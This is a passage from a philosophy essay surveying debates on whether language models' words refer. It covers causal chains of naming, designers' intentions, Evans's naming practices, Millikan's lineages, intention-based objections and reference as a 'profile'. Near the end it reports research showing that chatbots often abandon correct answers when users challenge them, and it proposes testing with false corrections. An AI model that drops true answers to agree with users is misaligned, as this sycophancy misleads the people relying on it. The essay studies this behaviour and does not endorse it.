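A model trained on the article that Luke read may also produce "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Sceptics object that the model has received only strings of symbols, and that strings alone don't determine what they refer to. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that people have used these strings to refer to things, and that this history can determine what a word refers to even if the model has no access to it. Luke is also misinformed about the history of the name "Peano", which he thinks goes back to the man who proved incompleteness.

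They argue that whether the chain continues through the model depends on whether the model belongs to our speech community. They don't claim to have a decisive answer, but they offer as evidence of membership that models "speak and interact in apparently linguistically ordinary ways". Performance therefore matters as evidence that a model is in a position to inherit reference, not that it knows anything about Peano.

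They end with Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber with only a text screen that responds to his brainwaves. He gradually becomes an apparently competent user of English, and writes "Get me out of here!" and the sentence about Peano. Most people would presumably accept that he refers to Peano. The example is good evidence that isolation from the world doesn't prevent reference. But Izzy is a human who presumably wants to get out, so the example doesn't show that a system without wants or intentions could refer in the same way.

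Steffen Koch (2025), in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, argues that a language model doesn't need the intention Kripke required, because its design serves the same purpose. The intention keeps later uses of a name consistent with earlier ones, and developers build language models to use words as they are used in the training texts.

### What the designers intended

Wheeler, in *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, objects that training uses those texts only as data on which sequences of words are probable, not as sentences about anyone. Someone might likewise count how often "and" occurs in philosophy books without caring what Kant meant. The comparison seems unfair to Koch, since a model goes on to produce "Peano" where people would, while someone counting words doesn't go on to use them. Wheeler also relies on ChatGPT's descriptions of how it works, but these mostly repeat public documentation,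 and even an accurate account of token prediction can't settle whether a chain of reference continues through it.

Wheeler nonetheless thinks that a model's names refer, because of what its designers intended. He gives the example of an email account he shares with his son, who is also called Samuel. Their bank sends it automatic messages for "Samuel", and each message refers to one of them, although nobody at the bank had either man in mind. The name refers because the bank and its customers share a general intention that it should pick out a particular customer. Similarly, a thermostat can display a true statement about the temperature without intending anything, because its makers designed it to. Designers built language models to produce true and relevant sentences, and when the models do so, the names in those sentences refer. On his view, if a duplicate of the model arose by accident,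 its sentences would be neither true nor false.

Stone and Stojnić accept this kind of explanation for older programs, such as one that turns a weather simulation into a written forecast, because engineers decided which words would express which data. Nobody made such decisions for a chatbot, so when ChatGPT wrote "those pieces" to Guinzburg, no designer had determined that the phrase should refer to her essays.

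Wheeler could reply that a general intention is enough, as it is in the bank example. But the bank's program passed on a customer's own name, which he had entered on a form. Designers who want a model to use "Peano" as people do also rely on people having settled whom the name refers to. Their intention therefore seems more like a way of extending the chain than an alternative to it.

The two explanations give different results when designers have some other aim. Suppose a linguist trains a model on the same texts only to measure how predictable English is, and doesn't care whether the model's sentences are true. The model's "Peano" probably doesn't refer on Wheeler's account, but it does on Koch's, because the model still follows the usage in the texts. Koch's answer seems better, since Luke's "Peano" would refer to Peano whatever his teachers hoped to achieve.

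### Producers and consumers of a name

In *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, Grindrod (2024) argues that we should apply theories of language to a model's words, rather than theories of mental content, because theories of language explain how speakers can rely on an existing system of meanings.

Gareth Evans, who developed one such theory, doubted that intending to preserve a name's reference is enough to preserve it. "Madagascar" was once a name for part of the African mainland, but Europeans who meant to follow local usage ended up applying it to the island. In a 1982 book, Evans proposed that a name belongs to a practice, a body of information that a community associates with the thing named. Producers can recognise that thing and add new information about it, while consumers, such as everyone who uses the name "Aristotle" today, only draw on what producers have supplied.

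Grindrod argues that a language model is a consumer of every name it uses, citing as evidence that models have stored the kind of information that makes up naming practices. Given "Barbara came to the UK to work in the NHS", for example, they can often tell that Barbara is a person, the UK a place and the NHS an organisation. Unlike people, they are never producers. This concedes something to sceptics, because the link between a model's names and the world depends on others. But some other systems may be producers. A system that uses a camera to recognise a bridge and report a new fault seems to add information much as a producer does.

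Evans also required a speaker to intend to take part in a particular practice. Grindrod drops this requirement, but the remaining conditions are still stricter than those of Kripke's chain. Luke has picked up one false sentence, and it isn't clear that this makes him a consumer of the practice.

The other theory, Millikan's account of language, applies selection to words rather than to states inside the speaker. A word or grammatical form survives because speakers and hearers both benefit when hearers respond to it in the usual way. For instance, statements have the function of producing true beliefs in hearers, and a statement has this function even if nobody believes it. A word's meaning on a given occasion therefore comes from its lineage, not from the mental state of whoever produced it.

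On Grindrod's reading, a language model's words belong to this lineage because training made the model sensitive to the reasons people used them. The ants' pattern doesn't, because it resembles English only by coincidence. Grindrod also excludes a bigram model, which chooses each word based only on the previous one, because its analysis of usage is too shallow. But a bigram model would produce "Peano" only because people had written it, and they wrote it because it was useful for talking about Peano. If lineage is what matters, the words of a very bad model may refer too. Anyone who denies that good performance creates reference should find this acceptable.

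### Do words refer at all?

Baggio and Murphy, in *On the referential capacity of language models*, accept that a chain of use may work for names, but point out that this covers little of language. "Democracy" and "love" don't lead back to an object that someone once named. The reference of "here" and "now" depends on where and when someone is speaking, and a language model doesn't seem to be anywhere in the relevant sense. They add that models process tokens, such as "motion" and "lessness", not the words that have histories of use. This last point seems weak, because printed words may refer even though the separate pieces of type used to print them don't.

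Their more general objection is internalist. They hold that people refer, rather than words themselves, and that people do so by using words to activate concepts and models of the world in their own minds. The ants' trail and Luke's message give a reader the same data, but she treats them differently because she suspects an intention behind the message.

Baggio and Murphy ask us to imagine a model trained only on photographs of ant trails that accidentally spell English sentences. They think it obvious that its output would have no philosophical significance, even if it were as fluent as a model trained on Wikipedia. A defender of the chain can agree, because people wrote Wikipedia to describe the world, while nobody used the trails to refer to anything. If the two models are equally fluent, it is natural to look for the difference in their histories. The example therefore supports the chain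 more than it undermines it, though the complaint about "here" and "democracy" still stands.

Some internalists are more open to the idea that language models' words have meaning. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argued in 2022 that a word can get its meaning from its role in reasoning, which a model could learn from text. This works best for words like "and". A system that infers the combination of two statements from the pair, and each statement from the combination, uses "and" as people do. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) that an electrical switch called an AND-gate follows the same pattern without meaning anything, so the pattern amounts to "and" only if the things it combines are already statements. Even if Piantadosi and Hill are right about "and", their account doesn't explain what makes "Peano" refer to Peano.

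### The argument from intention

Hattiangadi and Schoubye reject inherited reference altogether. Their argument has two premises:

1. An output has a literal meaning only if its producer has certain intentions, such as the intention to express a particular thought.
2. Language models don't have intentions of the right kind.

Conclusion: the outputs of language models have no literal meaning.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye support premise 1 with ambiguous words. Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a small flying mammal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat, so they take her to mean that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that she has said something false. If so, "bat" meant what she intended, not what her listeners understood. They then argue that every word is open to many interpretations, because any string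 of sounds or letters could belong to countless possible languages. The intention can be unconscious, as long as Sita's concept of the animal explains why she said "bat".

For premise 2, they argue that training teaches a model to predict tokens and gives it no concepts of the things words refer to. The same kind of network could process proteins or brain scans. They also claim that a model encodes "bat" the same way whichever kind of bat is meant. That is true only of the model's initial vector for the word. Mandelkern and Linzen cite a 2019 study of BERT in which the later vectors for an ambiguous word clustered by sense. A model's states can therefore distinguish the two senses of "bat", although distinguishing them isn't the same as intending one.

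Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that chatbots seem to make sense because readers supply an "ersatz" meaning. For example, a user asks whether any mammals can fly, and the chatbot replies that a bat can. The user interprets the reply as if a competent speaker had written it, and picks the sense of "bat" that makes it relevant. The user may learn something true this way, even though, on this account, the reply itself means nothing.

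Stone and Stojnić describe the dispute as three claims that can't all be true: chatbots' words are meaningful, meaning requires communicative intentions, and chatbots have no such intentions. They reject the second claim, so they can hold that chatbots' words are meaningful without crediting chatbots with minds. In one of their examples, Dr X wants a nurse to give Mary her medication at 6 pm. He points at Mary's room, looks at his watch and says, "She should receive her medication in two hours." But Mary has swapped rooms with Jane, and the watch stopped an hour ago. The nurse gives Jane the medication at the wrong time, and can fairly claim to have followed the doctor's instructions. His words therefore had a meaning he didn't intend.

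This shows that meaning can differ from what a speaker intends, but not that it can exist without any intention, since Dr X did intend to speak English and to refer to a patient. Emma Borg's work, which Grindrod discusses, suggests a better reply to premise 1. People may have needed intentions to set up a convention without needing an intention each time they follow it. If so, the history of "Peano" could determine which of countless possible languages the word belongs to, regardless of what happens inside its producer.

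Mandelkern and Linzen suggest that the surrounding words can settle what an ambiguous word means. If a chatbot answers a question about flying mammals with "bat" and goes on to describe wings, the word seems to mean the animal without any hidden intention to make it so. Hattiangadi and Schoubye raise a harder case, in which a chatbot tells a customer called Muhammad his credit score, although the training texts mostly used the name for a famous boxer. Context can help here too, because the name reached the chatbot through this customer's account. Without any context, "bat" may be indeterminate between the animal and the piece of sports equipment, but it is not meaningless in the way the ants' trail is.

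### Names that a model coins

In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024), Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald defend inheritance differently. A photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* is meaningful because it preserves what she wrote, even though the photocopier has no intentions. Lederman and Mahowald argue that new sentences from a model can also have derived meaning, because the model is causally sensitive to whether people can understand them.

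Hattiangadi and Schoubye test this by imagining a community whose language has the same grammar as English but very different meanings. If its texts had the same statistical patterns as ours, a model trained on them would have the same weights as one trained on ours. They conclude that models aren't sensitive to intelligibility. Even if they are right, this isn't an argument against inheritance in general. Luke's brain would also have been the same if everyone had used "Peano" for some other man, yet he would then have referred to that man.

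A newly coined name is harder to explain because it has no existing reference for a model to inherit. Lederman and Mahowald call this the novel reference problem. They suggest that models might refer with such names if they had beliefs, desires and intentions, which an interpretationist could attribute to them from their behaviour.

Suppose a language model with a camera inspects a bridge and reports a crack that nobody has recorded. It describes the crack as being on the third pier and names it "Elbow". A later report states that Elbow has grown by 2 mm. However, the system miscounted. The crack in its pictures is on the fourth pier, and there is a smaller crack on the third. Elbow seems to be the larger crack, since every measurement is of that one, and the report gives the wrong pier, just as Luke was wrong about Peano. The words "crack", "third" and "pier" may have inherited their meanings,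 but if "Elbow" referred to whatever fits the description, it would refer to the smaller crack.

Someone who thinks that reference requires intentions and that models lack them can consistently say that "Elbow" refers to nothing until an engineer reads the report and adopts the name. This answer is less attractive if no person ever reads the report and a repair robot repeatedly uses the name to find and seal the right crack. The name then works much as "tyfo" did for Vogt's robots.

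### Reference as a profile of use

In *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, Joo Yull Rhee accepts that models may inherit reference through a chain, but thinks this tells us too little about what reference involves. Rhee describes reference as a profile, a structured set of ways of using an expression, drawing inferences from it, accepting corrections and identifying the same thing again. Someone with a profile for Paris can recognise that the capital of France and the city with the Louvre are the same place, distinguish it from Paris, Texas, and accept correction if she says it is in Germany. Two people's profiles don't have to match. One student may follow a physics lesson through a diagram and another through the algebra, but they can still discuss the same quantities. A language model could have a derivative profile, formed from the traces of such exchanges in text.

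This gives performance a larger role than it has in Kripke's chain. Rhee points out that we can't inspect other people's thoughts, so we judge from what they say and do that they refer to Paris. But that is our evidence that they refer, not what makes them refer, and for names with a history the profile can't replace the chain. Luke refers to Peano even though he has almost no profile for him and couldn't tell him from Gödel. On Putnam's imaginary planet, people use "water", correct one another and recognise the stuff again exactly as we do, but their word refers to a different liquid.

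It may still help to show whether a speaker belongs to the chain. If someone tells Luke that Peano didn't prove incompleteness, he will probably say that he was wrong about Peano, not that he had been talking about Gödel all along. That answer would be evidence that he meant to use the name as others do, which is the intention Kripke required.

A chatbot might give the same answer just because a user challenged it. Stone and Stojnić cite research showing that chatbots frequently abandon correct answers when users challenge them. A fair test would therefore include false corrections. If a chatbot accepted 45 of 50 true corrections and only 5 of 50 false ones, its answers would depend on something about the topic, whereas if it accepted all 100, it would merely be agreeing with everyone.

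Profiles matter most for a name like "Elbow". Suppose the inspection system recognises the larger crack from a new angle, keeps its measurements separate from those of the smaller one, and changes "third pier" to "fourth" when an engineer points out the mistake. These performances are the best reason to think "Elbow" refers to the larger crack. Since the name had no earlier use from which to inherit its reference, they may also be part of what makes it refer to that crack.
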